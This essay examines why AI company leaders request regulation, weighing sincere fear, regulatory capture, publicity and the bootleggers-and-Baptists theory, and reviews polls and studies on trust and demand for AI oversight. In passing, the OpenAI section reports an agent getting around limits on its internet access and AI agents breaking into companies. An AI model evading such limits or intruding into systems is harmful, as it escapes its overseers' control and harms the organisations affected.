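When the head of an AI company calls the technology dangerous and asks for regulation, listeners have to guess why. A company's perceived motive is the reason people think it has for what it says or does, whether or not that is its real reason. Vice President JD Vance told reporters on 14 September 2026 that he felt "a little bit weird" about so many frontier AI companies "begging the government to regulate them", according to The Business Times' *The only guardrail AI needs is a 'high IQ' president, Trump says*. Others have felt the same since 2023 and have explained the companies' behaviour in at least four ways.

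### Sincere warning

The simplest explanation is that company heads mean what they say. Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic and leads its policy work, wrote in an October 2025 essay that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading, as Lee reported in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (2025). According to 404 Media, he also called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" in the essay and argued that companies should be open about what they are building.

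The best evidence for this view is that people with much less to sell say similar things. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, could have accused his former colleagues of faking their fear. Instead, he said that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

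The obvious objection is that people who think a product might kill everyone should stop making it. Company heads reply that their competitors would carry on without them, and the labs' own employees gave the same answer when they asked for the government's help. The answer is coherent, but a company that cared only about money could also give it.

### Rules that burden smaller rivals

David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, answered Clark's essay by accusing Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). This is a version of Stigler's argument that large firms may welcome rules their smaller rivals can't afford. An audit that costs a few million dollars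 would be a minor expense for OpenAI, but it could use up a start-up's budget for the year.

Clark called the accusation of regulatory capture "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Amodei also rejected the charge and that LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman defended the company. Amodei pointed out that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers and that California's SB 53 puts its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

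The revenue thresholds are a serious problem for Sacks's theory. The June draft of the federal bill used the same figure, which Hendrix notes would cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Very few start-ups have revenue close to that. Sacks could reply that a successful start-up will eventually reach the threshold, or that legislators will lower it once the regulatory system exists. Both are possible, but it would still be odd for a company that wanted to crush small rivals to support laws that mostly exempt them. Altman's 2023 licensing proposal fits the theory better, even though it exempted smaller companies.

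### Advertising the product's power

In a Los Angeles Times column, *Afraid of AI? The startups selling it want you to be* (2023), Brian Merchant argued that OpenAI's warnings about AI can also work as advertising. A business told that software could threaten civilisation may conclude that it can also handle ordinary tasks such as writing reports, and that rivals who buy it first will have an advantage.

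OpenAI gave critics an early example in February 2019, when it announced a text generator called GPT-2 but withheld the full version, citing the risk of misuse. The company's caution may have been sincere, but the decision brought the model far more press coverage than it would otherwise have had. OpenAI released the full version that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

A desire for publicity explains why AI companies talk about danger in general better than it explains why they support specific laws. A company that only wanted attention could issue a one-sentence statement and would have no reason to back a bill with penalties. AI-related stocks also fell after the September 2026 calls for a slower pace, which suggests that investors did not see the calls as good advertising. But OpenAI and Anthropic were not yet publicly traded, so the fall is weak evidence of how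 investors valued those two companies.

### Distraction from present harms

Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, argued in Scientific American in August 2023 that talk of human extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography. A company benefits if lawmakers focus on future models, because the resulting rules would not affect the products it sells today. Altman, for example, said the licensing scheme he proposed in May 2023 was meant for later models.

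Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with 10,800 people, they showed participants headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its present harms or about its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms. In every case, participants were more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

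The experiments do not settle the matter for Congress, because it is harder for a legislature to write two laws at once than for the public to worry about two things at once. The EU's recent record looks a little like what Bender and Hanna feared, since the EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses but kept the duties on frontier models. However, the same package addressed a present harm by banning tools that make sexual images of people without their consent. The contrast between future and present harm has also weakened since July 2026, when AI agents broke into real companies.

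### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle proposed a theory in which a sincere group and a self-interested group want the same rule. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he described how he arrived at it. In 1976 he joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a federal body, where he reviewed proposed regulations and expected to teach the regulators some economics. He was surprised to find that companies did not always oppose costly rules. Some feared he would succeed in eliminating those rules.

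Yandle took his example from laws that close bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists support such laws because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because their legal competitors have to shut for the day. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to pass the law, and the bootleggers have money to spend on getting it passed. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) argues that social regulation lasts when both groups demand it.

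The investor Marc Andreessen applied the "Baptists and bootleggers" theory to AI in 2023. Fortune (2023) reports that his example was Prohibition, with devout Christians as the Baptists and organised crime as the bootleggers. In AI, he said, the Baptists are the people who sincerely fear the technology, and the bootleggers are the heads of large AI companies, who hope for a cartel protected by government. He wanted AI companies to be free to build as fast as they like, but not to design rules that only they could meet. Fortune noted that Altman had said he also opposed regulatory capture, although he had recommended licences. Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups that would have to compete with OpenAI, so he had a commercial motive of his own for the argument.

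In a 1999 article, Yandle suggested a way to test such claims. Bootleggers care about the details of a rule, while Baptists may care mostly about the principle. A bootlegger would back a ban on Sunday sales but not on Sunday drinking, because he wants less competition but still needs customers. Yandle thought commercial motives were likely where a law prescribes a particular technology, treats new firms more strictly than old ones, or exempts existing plants.

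By these signs, the FRONTIER Act does not look much like a bootlegger's law, because its duties grow with a developer's size and it does not require a single testing method. Rep. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and an original co-sponsor, describes it as "focusing only on the handful of companies" at the frontier, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A commercial motive is easiest to see in preemption, which would spare developers from following several state laws and does little for safety by itself.

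Susan Dudley, who worked on regulation under several presidents, concluded in *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018) that the pattern is universal, but that the winning moral argument depends on who is in power. Under Trump, the most useful one seems to be that America must beat China. OpenAI used this argument in March 2025, when it asked the White House for relief from state AI laws.

The "bootleggers and Baptists" theory explains how a rule gets enough support, but not whether the rule is any good. Closing bars on Sundays may reduce drinking even if bootleggers paid for the campaign. Similarly, proof that Anthropic would profit from mandatory audits would not show that audits are useless.

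### Trump's argument

On 14 September Trump explained why he doubted the companies, asking when, in the history of business, anyone had seen an industry's leaders call for regulation that "if strongly implemented, will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy" (WLRN). His doubt is reasonable, because companies that seek regulation usually expect to survive it and often to gain from it.

In one of Yandle's cases, Congress required new coal-fired power plants in 1977 to install costly scrubbers, which clean the smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal that needed less cleaning. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern United States, because power companies now had less reason to buy cleaner coal from the west. In another case, from the early 1990s, the timber company Weyerhaeuser restricted logging on 320,000 acres of its own land to protect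 the northern spotted owl. But protections for the owl closed more than five million acres of federal forest to loggers, and lumber prices soared. Weyerhaeuser had employed biologists to look for owls on land it did not own, and its quarterly profit rose 81% in a year.

Philip Morris, which made the leading American cigarette, Marlboro, supported the 2009 law that put tobacco under the Food and Drug Administration. Limits on advertising make it harder for smaller brands to win customers. Two competitors, Reynolds and Lorillard, opposed the law. The law also barred the agency from banning cigarettes altogether, so even strong enforcement could not have put Philip Morris out of business.

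DuPont came closest to what Trump says never happens. It was the world's largest maker of CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, and in 1986 it called for an international limit on them. Two years later it announced that it would stop making them. But CFCs were a small part of its sales, and it was well placed to sell the substitutes.

Trump is right that companies don't normally ask for rules that would ruin them, but the heads of AI companies haven't done so either. Amodei asked for audits, testing and some control over the pace of progress, and rejected a halt. Six companies, including his, have since promised outside audits without a law requiring them. A permanent ban on superintelligence like the one Bernie Sanders wants might well bankrupt a company that has spent heavily expecting better models, but Amodei, Altman and Musk did not ask for one. Trump could reply that "strongly implemented"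 is the important part, since a hostile regulator with the power to suspend training could destroy a company. But if the company heads knowingly accepted that risk, their request is better evidence that they are sincere.

Companies may also ask for a mild law because they fear a harsh one. Mark Zuckerberg called for new internet rules in 2019, when Facebook faced criticism in several countries over privacy and elections. AI developers now face a similar choice, as states pass their own laws and a new Congress is about to take office.

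### What the public thinks

Few Americans take the companies' proposals at face value. On 18 and 19 June 2026, the polling firm Verasight asked 1,690 adults why AI companies had proposed regulations for their industry. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) gives these results:

| Main purpose of the companies' proposals | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| To benefit the companies | 43% |
| To protect the public | 9% |
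| Both equally | 15% |
| Not sure | 33% |

Nearly two-thirds of people who gave a view thought the proposals mainly served the companies. Adults under 30 were the most suspicious, at 53%, compared with 39% of those aged 50 and over.

The wording probably affected the answers. The option about benefiting the companies described them shaping the rules to favour established players and block competition, which is nearly the same as Sacks's accusation. No option matched the view that the companies wanted publicity or weak rules. Verasight did not name any proposal, so respondents may have had different ones in mind, or none. Verasight later described the result as distrust of attempts to "self-regulate", although the question was about proposed regulations.

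Many people who have no strong objection to AI companies apparently still assume that a company asking for rules wants something for itself. This suspicion does not seem to come from a particular dislike of the AI industry. In the same survey, 37% thought AI companies did more harm than good and 27% thought the reverse. Oil and gas companies did slightly worse, at 40% and 25%, and social media companies did much worse, at 51% and 16%.

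In a YouGov survey on 13–15 May, CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults why AI companies encourage people to use AI. Large majorities named gaining power and replacing human workers, and smaller majorities named advancing science and medicine and making tasks simpler. The poll asked about promoting AI, so it cannot show why people think companies want regulation. But because people could accept several motives, it can show overlapping views that Verasight's question could not. Many Americans must think the companies are seeking power and also trying to do some good.

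The Verasight poll and the earlier CBS poll both ended before the July intrusions and the September calls for a slowdown. Reuters/Ipsos found that most Americans followed the news of those calls, but did not ask about motives. In mid-September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that people still tended to doubt that the companies would manage AI responsibly by themselves.

### Why a speech persuades so few people

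When the head of an AI company calls for regulation, a sceptic can reasonably remain almost as sceptical as before. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a belief on new evidence, explains why. The following numbers are invented.

Suppose sincere company heads ask for regulation 80% of the time, and strategic ones, who care only about their company's interests, ask for it 60% of the time because it makes them look responsible. A listener thinks a particular company head is equally likely to be sincere or strategic, then hears him ask for regulation. The chance that he is sincere and asks is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, and the chance that he is strategic and asks is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. The listener should now put the chance that he is sincere at 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.30), or about 57%.

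Now suppose the company head does something expensive, which a sincere leader would do 50% of the time and a strategic one only 10%. The same listener should go from 50% to 0.25 ÷ 0.30, or about 83%. The table also shows a distrustful listener who begins at 20%:

| Belief that the leader is sincere | After a call for regulation | After the expensive act |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57% | 83% |
| 20% | 25% | 56% |

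Economists call the expensive act a costly signal, which is evidence of sincerity because the sacrifice would be too great for an insincere actor. Michael Spence developed the idea in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), where a degree can be evidence of a worker's ability, even if the worker learned nothing useful, because less able people find a degree harder to get. The size of the sacrifice matters less than how much more often a sincere leader would make it than a strategic one. If a strategic leader would do the expensive thing 40% of the time, a listener who began 50% confident that the leader was sincere should move only to 56%, about as far as after a speech.

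People are also likely to disagree about why a company acted. When a company delays a product, one listener may see a sacrifice and another an attempt to avoid a lawsuit. Even when they agree about the act, the distrustful listener in the example ends up only about as convinced as the neutral one was after a speech.

Some polling suggests that action by AI companies would increase public trust in them somewhat. Just Capital, a group that studies how companies behave, surveyed 1,000 adults on 18 August 2026 about a pause in AI development. *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026), its report on the survey, says that 51% thought a pause would increase their trust in AI companies, but only 18% thought it would do so a lot. Even among people who opposed a pause, 31% said they would trust the companies more. Of those who said a pause would make no difference, 43% said this was because it would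 not change their distrust of AI. The exact figures are uncertain because the sample was not random and people are not very good at predicting their own reactions.

A survey by Anthropic supports the same conclusion. Americans most often chose holding AI companies legally liable for harm (47%) and putting safety ahead of growth (44%) as the best ways to ensure that AI benefits humanity. Either would place a real burden on a company.

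### Anthropic

Anthropic has the longest record of supporting laws that would bind it. Writing in the New York Times in June 2025, Amodei opposed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, calling it far too blunt, and asked for a federal transparency standard instead. In September the company endorsed SB 53 before California's legislature passed it. Anthropic later gave $40 million to elect candidates who want stricter rules.

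Sacks's attack shows that these positions angered an administration that could hurt the company. The Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026) describes an "uncomfortable relationship" in which the Pentagon tried to label Anthropic's models a security risk. That dispute was about how the military used the models, so it was not a penalty for lobbying. Still, a purely strategic company would have had good reason to keep quiet in 2025, when the White House and most of the industry opposed its positions.

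Anthropic's motives are harder to judge from its response to New York's RAISE Act. In June 2025, Anthropic's Jack Clark criticised the bill as too broad and warned that its fines could threaten smaller companies. Anthropic welcomed the final law in December, after Governor Hochul had cut the penalties. Clark's warning suggests that Anthropic was not trying to burden small rivals, but the lower fines helped Anthropic too.

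Other actions count against the company. In February 2026 it withdrew its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and it has kept training some of the most capable models. Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026) mentions that the company warned about existential risk in the prospectus for its planned share sale. The warning is weak evidence in either direction. Investors can sue a company that leaves a serious risk out of its prospectus, so the company's lawyers might have included the warning whether or not anyone believed it.

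Anthropic's offer to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee could be a much stronger sign that it is sincere if the evaluators can publish their findings without its permission, since those findings could hurt the company. If the company can keep the findings private, an insincere developer could easily make the same offer. Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's offer, according to the news agency ANI.

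### OpenAI

OpenAI's support for regulation has depended on who would write the rules. Sam Altman asked Congress for a licensing agency in 2023, and the company opposed SB 1047 in 2024. In August 2025, before California passed SB 53, OpenAI urged Governor Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed up to federal testing or the EU's code of practice. It welcomed both SB 53 and the RAISE Act after governors signed them, although its president was funding the network that later spent $8 million against the RAISE Act's sponsor. In September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules.

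A company might behave much this way because it honestly prefers one national standard, or because it prefers whichever law is furthest from taking effect. A company gives up almost nothing by supporting a law after the governor has signed it, so those statements of support should change few minds.

OpenAI's recent delays are more informative. Altman wrote in September that "pacing will be well worth this cost". In August the company had announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models, according to Axios. It paused more training in late September after an agent got around limits on its internet access, the Press Trust of India reported. On 28 September it held back its Astra 6.1 model because it had failed to meet safety standards in internal tests.

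The delays lost OpenAI sales and time, which a competitor could use. But OpenAI had reasons other than conscience to delay. Its agents had broken into at least two companies that summer, and another accident could have brought lawsuits or a government order. It also shelved the model a day before the White House meeting, where it helped to be able to say that the company was increasingly focused on safety, as Altman did in a television interview (Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026)). The tests were OpenAI's own, so nobody outside could easily check how bad the results were. A company acting strategically might fairly often have done the same after such a summer, so the delays are weaker evidence of conscience than the lost sales and time suggest.

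### Google, Meta and xAI

Google's record is mixed. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, signed the extinction statement in 2023 and agreed with Amodei in September 2026. But Google opposed SB 1047, and the Financial Times reported in June 2025 that lobbyists for Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were urging the Senate to pass the moratorium. Hassabis may be sincere but have little control over the company's lobbyists.

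Meta's actions match its public statements better than most AI companies' do. Zuckerberg did not sign the 2023 statement and has played down fears of runaway AI. His company lobbied against SB 53 and for the moratorium, and it funded its own super PACs. In September 2026 he reportedly promoted the voluntary accord. Meta has not asked for a strict law, so it has not been accused of seeking one for its own benefit, but it has an obvious commercial interest in avoiding one.

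People who deny that a law is necessary can also have a financial interest. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a conference on 14 September that pausing and pacing are "voluntary things" that companies could do if they feel out of control. Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, who would buy fewer of them in a slowdown. People who discount Amodei's warnings because he has something to sell should discount Huang's reassurance for the same reason.

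Musk's fear of AI can be hard to separate from his commercial interests. He has warned about AI for more than a decade, and he supported SB 1047 although it would have applied to his own company, xAI. But he registered xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed the letter asking leading labs to pause for six months, and a pause would have helped a newcomer catch up. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised xAI for releasing Grok 4 in July 2025 without publishing a safety report. Musk also signed the White House accord. He described it as companies "grading each other's homework", which he considered better than each company grading only its own.

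### Mixed motives and the FRONTIER Act

A sincere developer and a greedy one can both want the same law. If Anthropic believes that more testing is necessary, it will worry about losing customers to a rival that skips the tests. A law that makes everyone test removes that disadvantage, so the company has both a moral and a financial reason to support it. Because both motives lead to the same position, people can't determine which matters more to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, by thinking about his character. He may not know either, since people easily believe that what is good for their company is good for the world.

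The people behind an AI company also have different motives. Staff may join because they fear AI, while investors expect a return and lawyers want to limit liability. More than a thousand lab employees asked for government help with slowing AI development, but their employers' public positions had to satisfy the investors and lawyers too.

Developers' positions on the FRONTIER Act could be better evidence of their motives, because safety and profit conflict in some of the bill's details. Rep. Liccardo told Saxena that both the large developers and safety advocates already support disclosure, transparency and third-party auditing. That support commits the developers to little now that six companies have promised to hire auditors anyway. According to a Los Angeles Times commentary, the bill might not entirely satisfy either big technology companies or safety advocates, so the developers probably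 object to some of it.

Trahan's rewrite would be a better test of a company's motives because it would leave stricter state laws in force. A company that lobbied for that version would be asking for duties without the usual relief from state rules, which is hard to explain as bootlegging. One that supported audits only in return for preemption might still be sincere, but it would give the public little reason to think so.

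Legislators can regulate AI companies without first settling what their motives are. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, argues that AI companies need stronger incentives to prevent harm (MeriTalk's *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a 'Hoax'*). A penalty for hiding a dangerous test result gives a greedy company a reason to publish the result, which a sincere company would do anyway.

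## Whether distrust raises or lowers support for oversight

Most Americans distrust both the companies that develop AI and the government that would regulate them, but they still think the government has done too little. Researchers have suggested three ways in which trust might affect what people want. Distrust of business could create demand for regulation, because people want protection from companies they consider dishonest. Distrust of government could destroy that demand, because people expect a bad regulator to waste money or serve the industry. Or people may compare the two and give power to the side they distrust less. These hypotheses predict different changes in support for regulation:

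| What drives support | If people lose trust in companies only | If people lose trust in government only | If people lose trust in both equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust of business | Rises | Stays the same | Rises |
| Distrust of government | Stays the same | Falls | Falls |
| Which of the two people trust more | Rises | Falls | Stays the same |

### Why people might want a corrupt regulator

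*Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) makes the best-known argument that distrust creates demand for regulation. It compared up to 57 countries and found that opening a business took more official steps where fewer people trusted one another. Differences in distrust accounted for about a third of the variation between countries, although the pattern did not hold among poor countries taken separately.

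This is puzzling, because people who distrust one another usually have corrupt officials too. The economists built a model to explain why such people would still want officials to have more power. It has four steps:

1. Each person grows up to be honest or dishonest, depending on what their family teaches them. The economists call honest people "civic".
2. Each person learns how much they could produce as an entrepreneur, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A dishonest entrepreneur also harms everyone else, for example through pollution or unsafe goods. The harm, called e, is greater than 1, so it always exceeds what the entrepreneur produces. People who do not start a business do routine work, which counts as zero.
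3. Society votes on whether to regulate who may open a business.
4. If it votes for regulation, officials drawn from the same population make the decisions. An honest official turns everyone away. A dishonest official admits anyone who pays a bribe, which honest entrepreneurs refuse to do.

A dishonest official earns the most by setting the bribe at 1/2. A higher bribe would deter too many people, and a lower one would bring in too little from each. Only dishonest entrepreneurs who can produce more than 1/2 find the bribe worth paying.

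Let u be the share of people who are dishonest. If we ignore a tiny bonus that the model gives to honest entrepreneurs, society's total output minus the harm is:

- without regulation, 1/2 − u × e;
- with regulation, (u² ÷ 2) × (3/4 − e).

Without regulation, everyone opens a business and produces 1/2 on average, and the dishonest entrepreneurs do harm. With regulation, a business can open only when a dishonest entrepreneur meets a dishonest official, which happens with probability u × u. Only half of those entrepreneurs pay the bribe and open. They produce 3/4 on average, and each does harm e.

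Suppose the harm is 2. The table shows how society does at different levels of honesty:

| Share of people who are honest | No regulation | Regulation, with bribes | No private business at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.100 | −0.025 | 0 |
| 50% | −0.500 | −0.156 | 0 |
| 0% | −1.500 | −0.625 | 0 |

In this example, society is better off without regulation as long as more than about 73% of people are honest. Below that level it does better with regulation, even though every business that opens has paid a bribe, because the bribes happen to keep out half of the harmful entrepreneurs. Aghion and colleagues sum up the view of people in a wholly dishonest society as "Government is bad, but business is worse." These people would do better still if the state allowed no private business, so they want even more government control than they have.

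The model has two stable outcomes because parents' expectations about regulation affect how they raise their children. If parents expect regulation, dishonesty is more profitable, since a dishonest child can bribe their way into business or collect bribes as an official. More children then grow up dishonest, which makes regulation more necessary. If parents expect no regulation, there will be no bribes to collect, and the small bonus makes honesty slightly more profitable. Children then grow up honest, and nobody sees a need for regulation.

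Surveys of individuals partly support the model. Respondents in rich countries and formerly communist ones rated, on a scale from 1 to 10, whether the government should take more responsibility for providing for people. Those with no confidence at all in major companies wanted more government, scoring 0.20 points higher than similar people in the same country. Those with no confidence in civil servants did not want less government. They scored 0.03 points higher, which could easily be chance. But the 0.20-point difference is small, and the question was about welfare as much as regulation.

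The result was more striking in formerly communist countries, where people who distrusted the government were 3 percentage points more likely to think a planned economy could sometimes be better than a market one. The difference was 8 points among people who distrusted foreign companies.

Regulation may also affect trust. Between 1990 and 2000, distrust of civil servants rose by 12.5 points more in formerly communist countries, where governments had given up much of their control over business, than in rich ones. The model predicts this because deregulating business in a dishonest society creates more chances to take bribes. However, these countries also went through deep recessions and changed their systems of government, so deregulation may not have been the cause.

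American opinion on AI looks a lot like the low-trust outcome in the model, since people want more regulation from a government they don't trust. But every dishonest business in the model does the same amount of harm, so keeping any of them out is useful. In frontier AI, the companies with the most money to influence a regulator also train the most powerful AI systems. A captured regulator might stop only small companies whose systems pose little danger. People who expected that would have much less reason to prefer a bad regulator to none.

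### Whether people compare companies with government

Andrei Shleifer co-wrote the 2010 paper, but in 2003 he and Edward Glaeser had argued that tolerating market failures can be better than regulating them when regulators are weak and open to corruption. There is some evidence that voters think this way. Stefan Svallfors studied 29 European countries and found that people who considered their government efficient and fair were more willing to support higher taxes and spending, according to a working paper by Pitlik and Kouba (2014).

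Pitlik and Kouba (2015), in *Does social distrust always lead to a stronger support for government intervention?*, tried to reconcile the two views. They pointed out that someone who trusts strangers will usually trust both company managers and officials. Such a person has less reason to want regulation, because companies seem honest, but also less reason to fear it, because regulators do too. Pitlik and Kouba therefore expected trusting people to want less government intervention only if they had more confidence in companies than in the government.

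They tested this with surveys of more than 100,000 people in 37 developed countries from 1990 to 2008. They combined answers to three questions, on state ownership of business, the government's responsibility for people's welfare, and whether competition is good or harmful. The effect of trusting strangers did depend on how much confidence people had in companies and in the state. On this view, someone who loses equal trust in AI companies and in Washington should want about as much regulation as before.

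The economist Pál Czeglédi doubts that people make this comparison. In *Why does the confidence in companies, but not the confidence in the government ...* (2022), he argues that confidence in companies accounts for most of the effect Pitlik and Kouba found, and confidence in the government for very little. When he analyzed each country and survey year separately and then studied the results together, again only trust in companies mattered.

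Czeglédi thinks people compare a flawed market with an ideal government instead of a real one, which economists call the nirvana fallacy. He illustrates it with George Stigler's remark about a singing contest whose judge hears only the first singer and gives the prize to the second. Most people have little reason to put in the time and effort it takes to learn how regulation can fail.

If he is right, low trust in the federal government should do little to reduce support for AI oversight, while low trust in the companies should increase it. He also found that trust in companies mattered more in individualist countries, and the United States usually ranks near the top on measures of individualism. But American politicians often talk about government failure, so Americans may be less likely than others to imagine an ideal regulator. His data cover attitudes to markets in general, and these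 may not carry over to a technology that some people think could kill them.

### What Americans wanted in 2023

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) asked directly about AI, using a survey of 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023, when Altman had just testified and the extinction statement was new. Respondents rated their agreement with several policies from 1 to 7. The study averaged three ratings to measure support for slowing AI development, through government regulation or public campaigns, and another three to measure support for banning advanced AI. The proposed bans covered AI smarter than humans, data centres large enough to train it, and sentient machines.

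The researchers then estimated how support differed between people with more and less trust, after adjusting for age, income, politics and other characteristics. They repeated the analysis with a measure of how dangerous people thought AI was. The table gives the results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers vary:

| | Slowing AI | Slowing AI, adjusted for perceived risk | Banning advanced AI | Banning advanced AI, adjusted for perceived risk |
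|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.05 (may be chance) |
| Trust in AI technology | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | – | 0.49 | – | 0.59 |

The −0.27 means that people whose trust in AI companies was one standard deviation higher (about 1.8 points on a seven-point scale) tended to score about 0.4 points lower on support for slowing AI. These figures support both simple hypotheses. Support for government action was higher among people who trusted the government more and among those who trusted the companies less.

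The result for government is partly due to how Bullock and colleagues measured trust. Two of their three questions asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI, so someone could score high without thinking officials are honest. When they used only the question that mentioned trust, the figure for government fell to between 0.08 and 0.09, which is small but still unlikely to be due to chance.

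A simpler comparison gives the opposite result. People who said they trusted governments were on average less keen to slow AI (a correlation of −0.28), because they usually trusted the companies and the technology as well. The relationship turns positive only between people who have the same level of trust in companies and the same level of trust in AI. Of two such people, the one who trusts the government more also trusts it more relative to the companies. We would expect a positive relationship here if people compare their trust in government with their trust in companies, although the researchers did not set out to test that idea.

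Perceived risk mattered more than any kind of trust. It may also explain the link between distrust of companies and support for bans, which was no longer clear once the researchers adjusted for perceived risk. Perhaps people who distrust OpenAI conclude that its products are dangerous and want a ban for that reason, or perhaps people who fear AI come to distrust anyone who builds it. A survey taken once cannot distinguish between these explanations.

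### What people in seven countries wanted in 2025

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. They asked how strongly people agreed that "AI requires regulation", again on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.28 overall and 5.40 in the United States, and every country averaged above the midpoint.

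Trust made little difference to the answers. People with high trust in technology firms scored 0.13 points higher than those with low trust, and for trust in government the difference was 0.12 points in the same direction. Both differences could be due to chance. People who saw AI mainly as a risk scored 0.63 points higher than those who saw it mainly as an opportunity.

The political scientists also looked at whether people agreed at all (a score of 5 or more), rather than how strongly. On that measure, people with high trust in technology firms were more likely to want regulation, and the difference was probably not due to chance. This contradicts the idea that distrust of business creates demand for regulation. One possible explanation for the result is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, which could have raised the same people's scores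 on both questions. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than their main experiment.

In that experiment, each person saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, in policing or in warfare and chose one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, came from government authorities or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally. Because the features are combined at random, this method, called a conjoint experiment, shows how much each one affects people's choices.

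People cared far more about what a rule was for than about who wrote it. They were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety instead of innovation, but only 3 points less likely if technology firms had written it instead of the government. They were also 3 points more likely to choose a proposal if it was international. In the workplace, they had no clear preference between government and firms.

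Trust had more influence on whom people wanted in charge. People who trusted their government preferred government rules more strongly than others did. Those who trusted technology firms preferred them less strongly but still leaned slightly towards them. Distrust may therefore affect whom people want to regulate AI more than whether they want it regulated.

### Why the two studies disagree

The wording of the questions probably explains much of the difference. Almost anyone can agree that AI "requires regulation", including someone who wants a label on chatbots and someone who wants to shut down OpenAI. With so much agreement, there is little variation for trust to explain. But slowing or banning AI has an obvious drawback, and people who trust the companies have more reason to think it outweighs the benefits.

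The studies also differed in how they measured trust in government. Lundgren and Tallberg asked about confidence in the government generally, while most of Bullock and colleagues' measure concerned the government's power over AI. A voter who dislikes the president may still believe that the Commerce Department could run an audit programme.

Lundgren and Tallberg also estimated a single relationship between trust and support across seven countries. They allowed average support to differ between countries, but assumed that trust was related to support in the same way in each. Trust in government may go with support for regulation in Germany but mean something quite different in China, where telling a stranger that you distrust the government is risky. Opposite effects in different countries could cancel out in the combined estimate.

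Americans also trust the government more when their own party holds the presidency. Someone could have gained or lost trust when Trump replaced Biden between the two surveys without changing their view of AI.

Both studies took perceived risk into account and found that it mattered more than trust, so their findings are closer than their summaries suggest. They differ mainly on whether trust still has a modest effect among people who are equally worried about AI.

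### Experiments that could settle it

Neither team randomly varied people's trust, so neither can show that distrust causes support for regulation. Bullock and colleagues leave that to future experiments, but experiments that vary trust and then measure support for AI rules are hard to find. The conjoint experiment comes closest because it varied who would write the rules. It shows how people react to a government or a technology firm writing them, but not what people would want if they trusted that government or firm less.

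A researcher could show half of a sample a true report of Anthropic withdrawing its promise to pause, show the other half an unrelated story, and then ask both groups whether they support audits. But the report might also make people think AI is more dangerous, so the researcher would need a second story about company misconduct unrelated to safety, such as overcharging customers. If that story also raised support for audits, distrust would be a likelier cause than fear.

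### Whom people choose when they trust neither side

Someone who trusts neither the companies nor the government might want outside experts to test AI, might accept a public agency as the lesser evil, or might prefer to stop development. Vigers and Lall (2025), in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report a Gallup survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project that covered the first two of these. Respondents could choose more than one answer:

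| | Who should make the rules | Who should test AI before release |
|---|---|---|
| The US government | 54% | 48% |
| Companies working together | 53% | Not an option |
| Each company for itself | 16% | 37% |
| Independent experts | Not an option | 72% |

People were much more willing to let a company test its own product than to let it write its own rules. That makes sense, since a company has to test its product anyway, and outsiders can repeat the test. Independent experts were the most popular choice for testing by a clear margin, and at least 24% of respondents must have chosen them without also choosing the government. Some of these people probably distrust the government, but others may think it lacks the skill to do the testing.

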